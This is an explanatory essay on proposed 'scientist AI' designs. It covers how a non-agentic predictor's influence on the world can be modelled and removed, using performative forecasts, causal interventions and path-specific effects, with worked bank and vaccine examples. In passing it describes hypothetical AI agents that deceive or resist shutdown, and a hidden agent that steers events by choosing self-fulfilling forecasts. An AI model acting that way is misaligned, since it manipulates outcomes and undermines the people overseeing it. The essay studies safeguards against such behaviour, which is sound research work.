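# What counts as the system when a scientist AI's influence is removed: readers, tools and derived models

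## What is a scientist AI, and why should it ignore its own effects?

A scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that estimates how probable statements about the world are, explains its estimates, and pursues no goals in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues gave the fullest early account in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), offering it as an alternative to AI agents, the systems that leading companies are building to plan and act by themselves. An agent with a badly specified goal may deceive people or resist shutdown because doing so helps it reach the goal, a reason that a system that only predicts and explains would lack. Bengio and his colleagues think such a system could still do much useful work, such as helping scientists form and test hypotheses or vetting the actions an agent proposes.

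The first author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to monitor other AI systems. Until then, the case for a scientist AI rests mostly on argument and proof.

### Predictor, Scaffold and Guardrail

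Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the system into parts. The trained part, the Predictor, takes a statement y, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and any context x the questioner supplies, and returns a probability, Q(y | x). They want this probability to be as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability one reaches by starting from a broad prior over possible accounts of how the world works and updating it on a fixed set of data.

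The designers rely on two features of its training to keep the Predictor from having goals. First, most text enters the data as a record that somebody said something. A false claim on a website therefore counts as evidence about its author, and the Predictor learns to explain the claim, whereas an ordinary language model would learn to repeat it. Second, no part of the training rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after people see its answers, which the designers call consequence-invariance.

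The Scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor that decides what to release. It may release the Predictor's estimate, a different number, or nothing. The 2026 paper treats the released answer, or deployed output, as a separate variable from the Predictor's internal estimate. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold runs the Guardrail, a Predictor used to estimate how likely a specified harm becomes if the answer is released. The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a set threshold compared with giving no answer. For example, if release would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7.

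Consequence-invariant training is meant to give the Predictor no motive to steer events, but its answers will still have effects because people will read them and act on them. Bengio and colleagues conceded in their 2025 proposal that even a system that only answers questions, which the older literature calls an oracle, may count as an indirect agent, since its answers inform people who act.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

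Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the probability of the event it is about. Such a prediction can make the event more likely or less likely. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. If the forecast probability is high, depositors who read it withdraw their money, and the run happens partly because the newspaper forecast it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives an example of the opposite effect, in which forecasters call a candidate's victory nearly certain, so her supporters stay home and the race tightens.

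*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for this second case, in which an announcement pulls the true probability towards one half, and pulls harder the closer the announcement is to 0 or 1. Suppose the candidate would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast. Announcing 0.9 lowers her chance to about 0.64, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. Announcing 0.777 lowers her chance to 0.777, so the forecaster can publish that number and be right.

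*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's view that any economic forecast with authority and reach would cause activity that made it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces p, and call a forecast self-consistent when f(p) = p. On a plot of f against p in a unit square, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is a self-consistent forecast.

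It may also meet the diagonal several times. For their bank, Oesterheld and colleagues chose the curve

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has three self-consistent forecasts: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper announces 10 per cent, the bank will very probably be fine. If it announces 90, a run will very probably follow. Either forecast passes the ordinary test of honesty, and whoever picks between them has gone a long way towards deciding what happens to the bank.

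Accuracy does not settle the choice. Suppose forecasts are scored by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected error is 0.09 at both the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts, and 0.24 at 60 per cent. But a system that learned to minimise this error on its published forecasts would announce 100 per cent, which has the lowest expected error on the curve above, 0.054, and produces a run with probability 94.6 per cent. That forecast slightly overstates the danger, but it scores well because it makes the run nearly certain and therefore easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score almost never equals the probability that it brings about.

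The designers of the scientist AI forbid that kind of training, so they need not expect the 100 per cent forecast. But they still face more than one consistent answer. An explicit rule or an accident of training has to select 10 or 90, and the question gives no reason to prefer either. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes any such selection rule as a lever that a system could learn to pull. How worrying this is depends on how far one trusts the training to have produced a Predictor without preferences.

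The designers also cannot simply tell the Predictor to ignore its own influence. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that an estimator that ignores its influence risks systematic error, while one that accounts for it may acquire an incentive to choose whichever outputs make its estimates come true. Both the overview and the 2025 proposal address this dilemma by changing the question the Predictor answers, which requires a causal model.

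### Observing a variable and setting it

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each, which says how the variable's direct causes, plus some independent chance, determine its value. Take a simpler bank, with invented numbers. One bank in five is weak. The newspaper's AI has seen the accounts, and the newspaper prints an alarm when the bank is weak and at no other time. The chance of a run depends on the state of the bank and on the alarm:

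| | Alarm printed | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bank | 90% | 50% |
| Sound bank | 30% | 5% |

A reader who finds an alarm in the newspaper learns that the bank is weak, and should put the chance of a run at 90 per cent. This estimate comes from observation, so it reflects both what the alarm reveals about its causes and the fear it creates among depositors.

Now suppose a prankster gets into the print works and inserts the alarm regardless of the accounts. The bank is weak with probability 0.2, as before, so the chance of a run is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42 per cent. Depositors are just as frightened, but the alarm no longer gives any information about the accounts. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, written do(alarm = printed). To work out its effects, we remove the variable's rule from the model, set the variable to the chosen value, and leave every other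 rule unchanged. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention in this sense, with the prediction as one of the direct causes of the outcome.

### Asking about a world without the answer

An intervention that takes away the AI's answer removes the lever. Suppose the bank is weak, the AI has seen its accounts, and someone asks how likely a run would be if the AI's answer had no influence. To find out, we keep everything known about the bank, set the alarm to absent, and read 50 per cent from the table. Looking at ordinary days without an alarm would wrongly give 5 per cent, because the bank is sound on those days. The counterfactual question keeps the evidence behind the answer and removes only the answer's effect on people.

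In the imagined world no announcement reaches the depositors, so the probability of a run is the same whatever the AI announces. The curve f becomes a flat line at 0.5, which meets the diagonal exactly once, so 0.5 is the only correct answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed an early version in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, an oracle that answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. It learns to do this because its trainers score it only on occasional answers that they withhold from everyone. The 2025 proposal took up the idea to address any remaining suspicion that the system contains a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues would ask for the probability of a future event on the assumption that the output has no influence on reality, for example because someone deletes it at once. The 2026 design puts more weight on what would follow from each answer the system might release, and leaves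 the Scaffold to choose among the consistent answers by explicit and audited criteria. Both designs need sound answers about situations that mostly never occur, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating their counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

Heitzig has a more basic complaint. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise is false, since the reader has just learned what the question supposed nobody would learn. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer as well, and the money and effort that go into the firm depend on it. A counterfactual answer describes a firm whose backers heard nothing, and she does not run that firm. (His own proposal keeps the influence and has the oracle report a set of probabilities, which a fixed rule determines, so that again there is nothing to select.)

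For the founder, he is surely right. But many people consult forecasts to decide whether to intervene, and they need a baseline. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions predictions of a medical condition, which doctors want so that they can prevent it. A doctor considering a treatment wants to know the patient's risk if nobody acts on the forecast, and that number is not wrong just because the treatment then makes it out of date. The remedy's drawbacks are greatest when the outcome depends on what the questioner comes to believe. In those cases, the questioner should at least know which scenario the number describes.

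It is easy to say what "the answer" is when there is one bank and one newspaper. Suppose instead that a group of hospitals asks a scientist AI every week how likely a shortage of some antibiotic is, and that last week's answer was 70 per cent. A pharmacist remembers the figure and has begun to ration the drug. The ordering software has stored the figure and doubled the standing order. A contractor has trained a smaller model on a year of these answers, so its weights carry some trace of them, and other hospitals now consult that model. This week the group asks again, on the assumption that the answer has no influence.

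If removing the system's influence means deleting this week's answer before anybody reads it, the rationing and the doubled order continue, the smaller model keeps giving advice, and the estimate includes their effects on the supply. If it means that none of the system's answers ever had any influence, the pharmacist is not rationing because of last week's figure and the order is at its old level, but it is unclear whether the contractor's model remains. The probability of a shortage may differ considerably between these worlds. In one passage of the 2025 proposal the output has no influence, and in another the scientist AI does not exist. The Guardrail has the same problem, because it measures harm against giving no answer, and giving no answer today leaves last week's in circulation. The counterfactual question therefore has no definite answer until somebody draws a boundary by specifying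 which variables count as the system and lose their influence in the imagined world.

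## What must be specified before a system's influence can be removed?

To turn "assume that the system has no influence" into a definite question, the questioner has to specify what to remove, what to replace it with, on what date the change starts, and which facts about the actual world to keep. The system's boundary determines what to remove. The other three choices can change the answer just as much, even for a forecaster who knows exactly how the world works.

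### One shortage, five probabilities

The numbers in this example are invented. A scientist AI warns a health service that a vaccine may run short next month. If nobody acts, the probability of a shortage is 0.8. The system's influence reaches the vaccine supply through three channels. A reader at the health service sees the warning and brings forward a delivery with probability 0.5. An ordering pipeline, software that places orders based on the system's outputs, increases its order with probability 0.8. A wholesaler acts, with probability 0.4, on advice from a model that another company made some months ago by fine-tuning the system, which means training its weights further for a narrower job.

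Each channel that acts halves the chance of a shortage. If channel i acts with probability a_i, it multiplies the chance by 0.5 with probability a_i and leaves it alone otherwise, so on average it multiplies the chance by 1 − 0.5a_i. The channels act independently, and with nothing removed the probability of a shortage is

0.8 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288.

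To remove a channel, we set its a_i to zero, which turns its factor into 1.

| What we remove | Calculation | Probability of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.288 |
| The reader's copy of the warning | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.384 |
| All the system's outputs, and the reader consults another forecaster | 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| All the system's outputs | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
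| All its outputs and the fine-tuned model | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The right figure depends on the decision. A clinic deciding how many doses to hold in reserve needs 0.288, because the reader, the pipeline and the wholesaler will all have had a chance to act by next month. The reader, deciding whether to go ahead with the delivery, needs 0.384, the risk if she does nothing and everyone else carries on. If the system stopped issuing forecasts and nobody looked for another, the risk would be 0.64. But people who need a forecast often find another one, and if the reader did so and acted on it with probability 0.25, her factor would be 0.875 and the risk 0.56. A manufacturer deciding whether to build spare capacity may want 0.80, the risk before any response that traces back to the system. A health service that declares an emergency whenever the probability exceeds one half would declare one at 0.56,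 0.64 or 0.80, but not at 0.288 or 0.384.

The example keeps the content of the warning fixed. In practice the reader and the pipeline would probably react more strongly to a higher figure, so 0.288 would depend on what the system announced, and the problem of several self-consistent forecasts could return. Removing only the reader's copy does not prevent this, because the pipeline still responds to the announced figure. The fine-tuned model is older than the warning, so 0.56, 0.64 and 0.80 do not depend on what the system announces today.

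### What goes in the answer's place

An intervention has to set a variable to some value. In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues represent silence with a special value of the deployed output, "noprediction". They also allow this value to trigger a safe fallback policy, so silence can have effects of its own. If the ordering software treats a missing forecast as a fault and places an emergency order, replacing the warning with silence removes one reason for extra orders but adds another.

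A default answer, such as the average shortage rate for the month, avoids that problem, though the reader may act on the default too. We could instead suppose that nobody ever built the system. Then no answer is missing, but we have to work out what the health service would have used in its place, perhaps an older forecasting office, a rival's product or guesswork. The figure of 0.56 comes from one such guess about the reader.

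Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) faced the same choice in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, where they tried to train agents that would not use certain parts of the world as a means to the agents' goals. They call those parts delicate, and their main example is a user's preferences. In their smallest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river for a reward of 10. Farquhar et al. instead score each action as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. The short path then earns no reward, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

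That test freezes the delicate part at its present value. This is the crudest replacement that Farquhar and his colleagues consider, and it works when little would have changed anyway. If designers know how the delicate part usually develops, they can use a rule that follows that pattern. Farquhar and his colleagues think the most principled option is to simulate what would have happened under a trusted default policy, which requires a good model of the whole system. In the vaccine example, the first method assumes that the reader keeps ordering what she ordered today, the second that she follows her usual seasonal pattern, and the third that her office goes back to the procedure it used before it had the AI. If orders normally rise before winter, freezing them at today's level will exaggerate the shortage.

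Farquhar and colleagues also require that the replacement not depend on anything the agent's action affects. Otherwise, the action would still have influence through the replacement. A default made by averaging the system's recent answers would fail this requirement, because today's answer would affect next week's default.

### From what date

If we remove the system's influence from this morning onwards, the wholesaler still has the model that the company fine-tuned months ago, and the answer is 0.64. If we start the removal before the company copied the weights, and count the copying as part of the influence, the fine-tuned model never exists and the answer is 0.80.

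An early date also requires more reconstruction. Some of the doses in the warehouse may be there because the system recommended a purchase last spring. If the removal starts last winter, we have to estimate what the stock would have been instead of using this morning's count, and any errors in that estimate pass into the forecast.

The formal setup of Bengio and colleagues favours a late date for removing the system's influence. They divide variables into the past, which contains the training records and everything that could have helped cause them, and the future, which includes the current system's deployed outputs. When a question includes an intervention on one of those outputs, the Predictor may change only its estimates of future variables. Asking what would happen if the system were silent today therefore leaves the whole recorded past unchanged.

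Under this rule, silencing a retrained system does not undo events already recorded in its training data. The 2026 paper allows observed effects of earlier answers to enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary observations, so if last spring's purchase appears in the new training records, it counts as part of the past. A questioner who wants the purchase undone has to ask for that explicitly.

### Which facts carry over

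An imagined world without the warning should still contain the factory breakdown that prompted it, just as the weak bank stayed weak when we removed the alarm. How much the imagined world shares with the actual one can change a probability even in a simple case. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds imagined worlds by copying a diagram of the actual world and editing the copy. In one example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In the imagined game, the red die has a six on every side. Holtman gives the probability that the imagined score is higher than the actual score as 5/6.

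This figure is correct if the green die shows the same number in both games, because the imagined score is then higher unless the actual red die shows a six. If we threw the green die again for the imagined game, the probability would be 160/216, or about 74 per cent. The edited diagram is the same in both cases.

A twin network is a diagram with two copies of every variable in the model, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world. Both copies depend on the same background factors, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. We make the change only in the imagined copy. The 2023 paper *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* explains that the calculation then resembles the one for an ordinary intervention, as long as observations and interventions are attached to different copies of a variable.

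In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew Armstrong's oracle in a diagram with an actual half and an imagined half. People read the oracle's answer only in the actual half, and its reward depends only on how well the answer matches the state of the world in the imagined half. The oracle therefore gets no extra reward for steering actual events.

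In the vaccine example, the two halves would share the factory's output, the weather and the number of children due a dose. They would differ in whether anybody received the warning, and in whatever follows from that. Suppose the reader has already brought forward a delivery because of the warning. We cannot copy it into a world where she never saw the warning, but it is still evidence, for instance that the supplier had doses to send. We enter the delivery in the actual half, update our beliefs about the shared background, and use those beliefs to work out the imagined half.

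That updating requires knowledge of mechanisms, which frequencies alone may not supply. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (2013) imagine two friends, Ann and Bob. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes nine times in ten, and when she stays away, he stays away nine times in ten. Tonight neither went. Would Bob have gone if Ann had? If illness or work occasionally keeps him from parties that Ann attends, the probability is 90 per cent. If instead the only exceptions occur when Bob is angry with Ann and does the opposite of what she does, the probability is 100 per cent, because he stayed away tonight as she did and so is not angry. Someone who had only counted attendances could not tell which answer was right.

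The vaccine example has the same difficulty if we ask about it afterwards. Suppose the month passes without a shortage, and an auditor asks how likely a shortage would have been without the system's outputs. Before the month began, the answer was 0.64. Now we also know that no shortage occurred, which suggests that background conditions were better than we feared. Balke and Pearl write the probability of an imagined outcome c*, given an imagined change â* and actual observations o, as

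P(c* | â*, o) = P(c*, o | â*) / P(o).

Here o is the absence of a shortage, which had probability 1 − 0.288 = 0.712. If people's responses to the system could never cause a shortage, then every case that ran short in the actual world would also have run short without the outputs. The probability of a shortage in the imagined world and none in the actual one is then 0.64 − 0.288 = 0.352, and the auditor's answer is 0.352/0.712, or about 0.49. If early orders can also cause shortages, for example because hospitals hoard, the answer may be higher. From 0.288 and 0.64 alone, we can conclude only that the answer lies between 0.49 and 0.90.

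### Removing a reader, or only what reaches her

"Remove the reader's influence" can mean fixing her action at "does nothing", which removes her as a variable, or cutting the arrow from the warning to her, so that she acts as she would have without the warning. Both give the same result in the simplest version of the example, where she acts only on the system's warning. The results differ once she has another forecaster. With the system's outputs gone, cutting the arrow leaves her reading the other forecast, and the shortage has probability 0.56. Fixing her action at "does nothing" gives 0.64, because it also removes the delivery she might have arranged on the other forecaster's advice.

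Besides responding to the AI, a real reader renews contracts and takes calls from suppliers. Deleting her may leave the imagined world short of vaccine because nobody is doing her job. To study the AI's influence, it is normally right to cut the arrow from the AI to her and keep her in the model.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer plans to eliminate the side effect and wants to know whether the drug will still be effective. Setting "headache" to zero for every patient would model the wrong situation, because people would still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them. The manufacturer needs to disable only the path from drug to headache. In Pearl's business example, which is closer to the reader's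 case, a firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor wants to predict what would happen if the competitor stayed in the market but did not react to that decision.

The do-notation does not express this directly, since it sets variables without changing arrows. Pearl observes that one could add a variable for the drug's effect on headaches and set it to zero, but he considers this unnatural. It is natural for software outputs, because the reader's screen and the ordering software can receive separate copies of the warning, and an engineer can blank one and leave the other. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a thought experiment of Pearl's into a general method for treating path-specific effects as the results of interventions, which makes claims about them falsifiable.

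Many diagrams in the literature are too coarse to show the choice. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the same oracle with a single arrow from its answer to the state of the world, and removes that arrow when the trainers withhold the answer. The state of the world includes the reader, the pipeline and every other recipient, so a modeller cannot use the diagram to disconnect one and keep the others. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller can often choose whether to merge or split variables, but stating a boundary between recipients requires splitting the variables. The design by Bengio and colleagues has one deployed output for each question, so setting it to "noprediction" removes the answer for everybody. The figure of 0.384 would require an extra variable for the reader's copy.

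### The effect along a chosen path

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along a chosen set of arrows. Let X be the system's output, with x for the warning and x* for a reference value, here silence. Let Y be the outcome, and let u stand for the background factors. We choose a set g of arrows that will carry the effect. Write f_i for the rule of any other variable and pa_i for its direct causes. Pearl replaces each rule with

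f_i*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i(pa_i(g), pa_i*(ḡ), u).

The term pa_i(g) contains the direct causes whose arrows belong to g, and these take their current values. The term pa_i*(ḡ) contains the remaining direct causes, and we fix these at the values they would have had under x*. The path-specific effect is the total effect, TE, of changing X from x* to x in the modified model, which Pearl calls M_g*:

SE_g(x, x*; Y, u) = TE(x, x*; Y, u) in M_g*.

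To measure the warning's effect through the pipeline alone, we let the pipeline respond to the warning while the reader behaves as she would under silence. The probability of a shortage is then 0.384, compared with 0.64 under silence, so the warning lowers it by 0.256 through the pipeline. The fine-tuned model is present in both cases because today's warning does not affect it. If only the reader responds, the probability is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the warning lowers it by 0.16 through her.

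These two falls add up to 0.416, but the warning's total effect is only 0.64 − 0.288 = 0.352, because each channel removes a proportion of whatever risk remains. The reader lowers the probability by 0.16 when the pipeline is idle, but by only 0.096, from 0.384 to 0.288, when the pipeline also responds. Pearl proved that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but need not do so otherwise. In general, the total effect equals one of them minus the effect of switching the other back. Here that means a fall of 0.256 through the pipeline, then a further fall of 0.096 when the reader also responds. The reader's share of the influence therefore depends on what the pipeline is doing.

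Some path-specific effects cannot be measured by any experiment on the variables in the model. Suppose the reader responds to the warning by arranging a delivery and telephoning the wholesaler, and we want only the effect of the telephone call. To calculate it, we must suppose that the wholesaler deals with the reader after she has seen the warning, while the warehouse deals with her as she would have been without it. No experiment can create this situation, because it would have to show her the warning and withhold it at the same time. Farquhar and colleagues report that the effects they want also cannot be identified from experiments once they extend beyond a single time step. They compute these effects in simulation, which requires further assumptions about how the actual and imagined worlds are related.

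Farquhar and his colleagues also found that removing a path from the calculation does not stop influence along it. In a simulation of content recommendation, 20 recommender systems chose among ten types of article for ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. The best-scoring recommenders periodically replaced the worst. When the scores were calculated as if the recommenders had not changed users' preferences, accuracy barely fell and preferences drifted less. But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random.

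Likewise, if the system reports 0.80, the risk without any of its influence, the reader may well bring the delivery forward because of it.

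## Where do the published scientist AI designs draw the line?

In the 2025 design by Bengio and his co-authors, the system answers questions about an imagined world in which its answer has no influence. In their 2026 design, the system predicts what would follow from each answer it might release, and they rely on its training to keep it from preferring any of the results.

### The 2025 proposal: an answer that nobody reads

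In the earlier design, the questioner removes the system's influence by including an assumption in the question. Bengio and colleagues let her assume either that somebody deletes the output at once or that somebody takes a mitigating action chosen in advance. The imagined world need not resemble the actual one, as long as the assumption does not contradict what the system already knows.

The two assumptions can give different numbers. In the vaccine case, the risk of a shortage without any of the system's outputs was 0.64. If the mitigating action is an emergency purchase that halves this risk, and the health service makes the purchase whatever the system's answer is, the risk falls to 0.32. In both worlds the outcome does not depend on the number the system reports, which is what the designers want. But the second world includes an extra purchase, and a reader who does not know this will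 think the vaccine supply is much safer than it is.

In another passage of the 2025 paper, on the design of experiments, the designers draw a wider boundary that excludes the AI's running program as well as its messages. They worry that a system looking for informative experiments might propose tampering with the source of the information. They would therefore treat the AI's computations as external to the imagined world, so that no plan could involve altering the AI's code.

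The 2025 design also gives the system no memory between questions, and identical questions get identical answers. The designers note that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next question would be a way to turn it into an agent. The rule covers only the system's own memory. The pharmacist who began rationing after last week's forecast still remembers the forecast, and this week's question may well mention the rationing as a fact about the world.

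In the design by Bengio and colleagues, one instance of the scientist AI computes a probability assuming its answer will have no influence. That probability is not enough to judge whether the answer is safe to show, so a second instance takes it as given, without changing it, and estimates what would happen if people saw it. If showing it would cause harm or breach an ethical guideline, for example by swaying an election, the system withholds it.

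This check looks for harm, so a harmless answer can pass it and still mislead. If the clinic that needed 0.288, the risk with everybody responding, receives 0.64 without an explanation, it will hold too many doses in reserve, and the second instance may not flag that as harmful. The second instance also has to work out how readers will react to a published number, which the first instance does not have to do. If the system can do that reliably, it could use the same ability to produce the answer, as the 2026 design does.

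### Every answer becomes a variable

To ask what an answer would cause, one needs the answer in the causal model. Bengio and colleagues begin in 2026 with ordinary statements, each of which is either true or false, such as the one about rain in Montreal. They then add statements about the system's released answers. For each question, consisting of a statement y and a context x, they write the released answer as

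Q̃ₙ(y | x),

where n is the number of records in the dataset that trained the Predictor. The answer is a binary number of fixed length, and each of its digits is a statement in its own right, with one further digit to record whether the system released any answer at all. They repeat the construction, because a statement about an answer is something one can ask about too. The result is a language in which somebody can ask how likely a shortage is if the system answers 0.7, or how likely the system is to answer 0.7.

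The designs therefore draw the line around each released answer separately. On a literal reading of the definitions, "Will the vaccine run short in March?" and "Will there be enough vaccine in March?" are different questions, so their answers are different variables. Silencing the first answer leaves the second in circulation, although either one reveals the other. Removing the information requires silencing the answers to all the questions that would reveal it.

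Explanations are a more serious case. The system can explain its estimate by listing the hidden facts it considered and the probability it assigned to each. But the deployed output in the formal definition is either a number or "noprediction", so it doesn't include the explanation. A health official may pay more attention to a paragraph about a failing factory than to the figure 0.64 beneath it. Setting the output to "noprediction" removes only the figure, unless the modeller adds a variable for the paragraph.

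Bengio and colleagues use the dataset index n to limit what an answer can affect. They allow only causal models in which the answers of a Predictor trained on n records do not cause, directly or indirectly, any of those n records. Otherwise an answer could help produce the evidence the Predictor derived it from, and that evidence would no longer be a fixed starting point.

The ban covers only a Predictor's influence on its own training data. A Predictor trained on 1,000 records cannot have influenced record 900, but the definition allows its answers to influence record 1,200. A successor trained on 2,000 records will then learn from record 1,200 as part of the past. The definitions do not state outright that outputs of earlier Predictors may be causes of the current data, but this reading fits the designers' remark that later datasets may record earlier consequences. It also fits their suggestion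 to set up small artificial cases where a prediction affects its own outcome and to add the results to the training dataset. If the predictions in those cases count as deployed outputs at all, they must come from an earlier Predictor.

### Why the system's own answer is not evidence

Having made the answer a variable, the designers require the Predictor to treat it as something set from outside. The Predictor must be able to answer questions of the form

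Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)),

that is, how probable y is, given x, if the system releases q as its answer to some question about a and b. The question inside the do-term may be the one at issue or a different one. They credit this treatment to earlier work on models that act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed what goes wrong when a model takes its own output for an observation.

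In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but nobody tells it where the prize was. When it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

Now the model has to choose. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it handles this choice as it would handle the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and if it had picked box 2 it would have become equally certain of box 2. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the chosen box. Taken as an observation, the choice gives

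P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1,

and taken as an intervention it gives

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

The sums run over the two possible locations. Only the weight on θ differs, because a choice made without knowing θ gives no information about it.

The error also spoils what the model learns next. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, the first calculation has given this event probability zero, and the rules of probability don't define how to update on it. With the second calculation, the model concludes that the prize is in box 2. Ortega and colleagues say that a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. They add that the correction requires knowing which way causation runs. If choosing a box caused somebody to put the prize there, the choice would determine where the prize was.

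A scientist AI that tries out possible answers could make the same mistake. When the Scaffold tests what would happen if the system announced a 90 per cent chance of a bank run, that figure is only a trial value. If the Predictor treated it as evidence that somebody had seen terrible accounts, every alarming trial answer would seem to confirm itself. The 2026 requirement rules this out by letting a trial answer change the estimate of what depositors will do next, but not the estimate of what is in the accounts.

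The distinction also matters when an answer is withheld. In the 2025 design, the assumption that somebody deletes the output is part of the question, along with the rest of the context, and a Predictor might treat it as evidence about the situation. Suppose, for illustration, that one situation in ten is dangerous, and that the Guardrail withholds 90 per cent of answers in dangerous situations and 10 per cent in safe ones. Learning that an answer was withheld then raises the probability of danger from 10 to 50 per cent, because withheld answers are equally likely to come from dangerous and safe situations (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). Setting the answer to "noprediction" from outside leaves the probability at 10 per cent. A questioner who wants only to remove the answer's influence needs the second calculation.

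### A forecast that survives its own release

Users can still ask the 2025 question in the later design by setting the answer to "noprediction". If nobody specifies what the system releases, the Predictor has to average over what it might release. In the weak bank example, a run had a 90 per cent chance with an alarm and a 50 per cent chance without one. If the Predictor has no information about the newspaper's plans and assigns an alarm a 60 per cent probability, its estimate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 per cent. This is a reasonable estimate for somebody who does not know what the newspaper will print, but once the newspaper comes out, the correct figure is either 90 or 50 per cent.

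For an answer that people will read, Bengio and colleagues therefore set a consistency condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

The Scaffold should release the forecast q only if the Predictor would still give q after accounting for its release. This is the self-consistent forecast of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, except that it uses the Predictor's estimate instead of the true curve f. It partly answers Heitzig's complaint, because the founder who asks about her startup now gets a number that accounts for her investors reading it.

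The drawback is that more than one answer can satisfy the condition. For the bank whose consistent forecasts were 10, 60 and 90 per cent, the Predictor can report what each forecast would do, but all three satisfy the condition. One criterion the designers list as acceptable for choosing is to prefer the consistent answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which here would be 10 per cent. The system therefore does help to decide what happens to the bank, but the choice follows a rule that people can read and audit rather than coming from the Predictor's weights.

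There may also be no consistent answer. Suppose a health service releases its emergency stock if the forecast risk of a shortage is 0.5 or more, and that the actual risk is 0.2 if it releases the stock and 0.8 if it does not. Any forecast below 0.5 then leads to a risk of 0.8, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to a risk of 0.2, so no forecast matches the risk that results from it. In the 2026 paper, the Scaffold can choose a forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch, which here is 0.5 and still wrong by 0.3. It would probably be more useful to tell the health service both risks, so that it can see that its own rule prevents a consistent forecast.

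A counterfactual answer avoids both difficulties. The designers accept them in return for forecasts about the world in which people will actually use the answer. In doing so, they also give up a safeguard they insisted on in 2025, that every question have a single correct answer, because a hidden agent could use any freedom of choice to steer events. In 2026 they guard against such an agent mainly by trying to ensure that training never produces one. They say they take inspiration from older proposals to put a finished superintelligence in a box, disconnected from the world, but that their more fundamental step is to train the AI inside the box.

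### What training may learn from

Bengio and colleagues forbid training the AI inside the box with any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor based on the real, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. The ban applies to the training loss, the rule for updating the weights, and the choice among saved versions of the Predictor.

Under the last item, the designers require a company to choose among saved versions of a Predictor by their performance on the fixed dataset. Suppose the company instead tried them all on the public and kept the one whose forecasts came closest to what happened. In the bank example, the version with the lowest expected error would be the one that announced 100 per cent, so the company would select the version that caused the run.

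LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with the training of ordinary assistants. Developers train those assistants to please people, which amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

The ban does not stop the Predictor from learning to forecast consequences. Training may penalise it for giving a different probability of a bank run from the one that the evidence supports, but not for causing the run. One construction in the 2026 paper keeps these apart by splitting the training objective into two terms:

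J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

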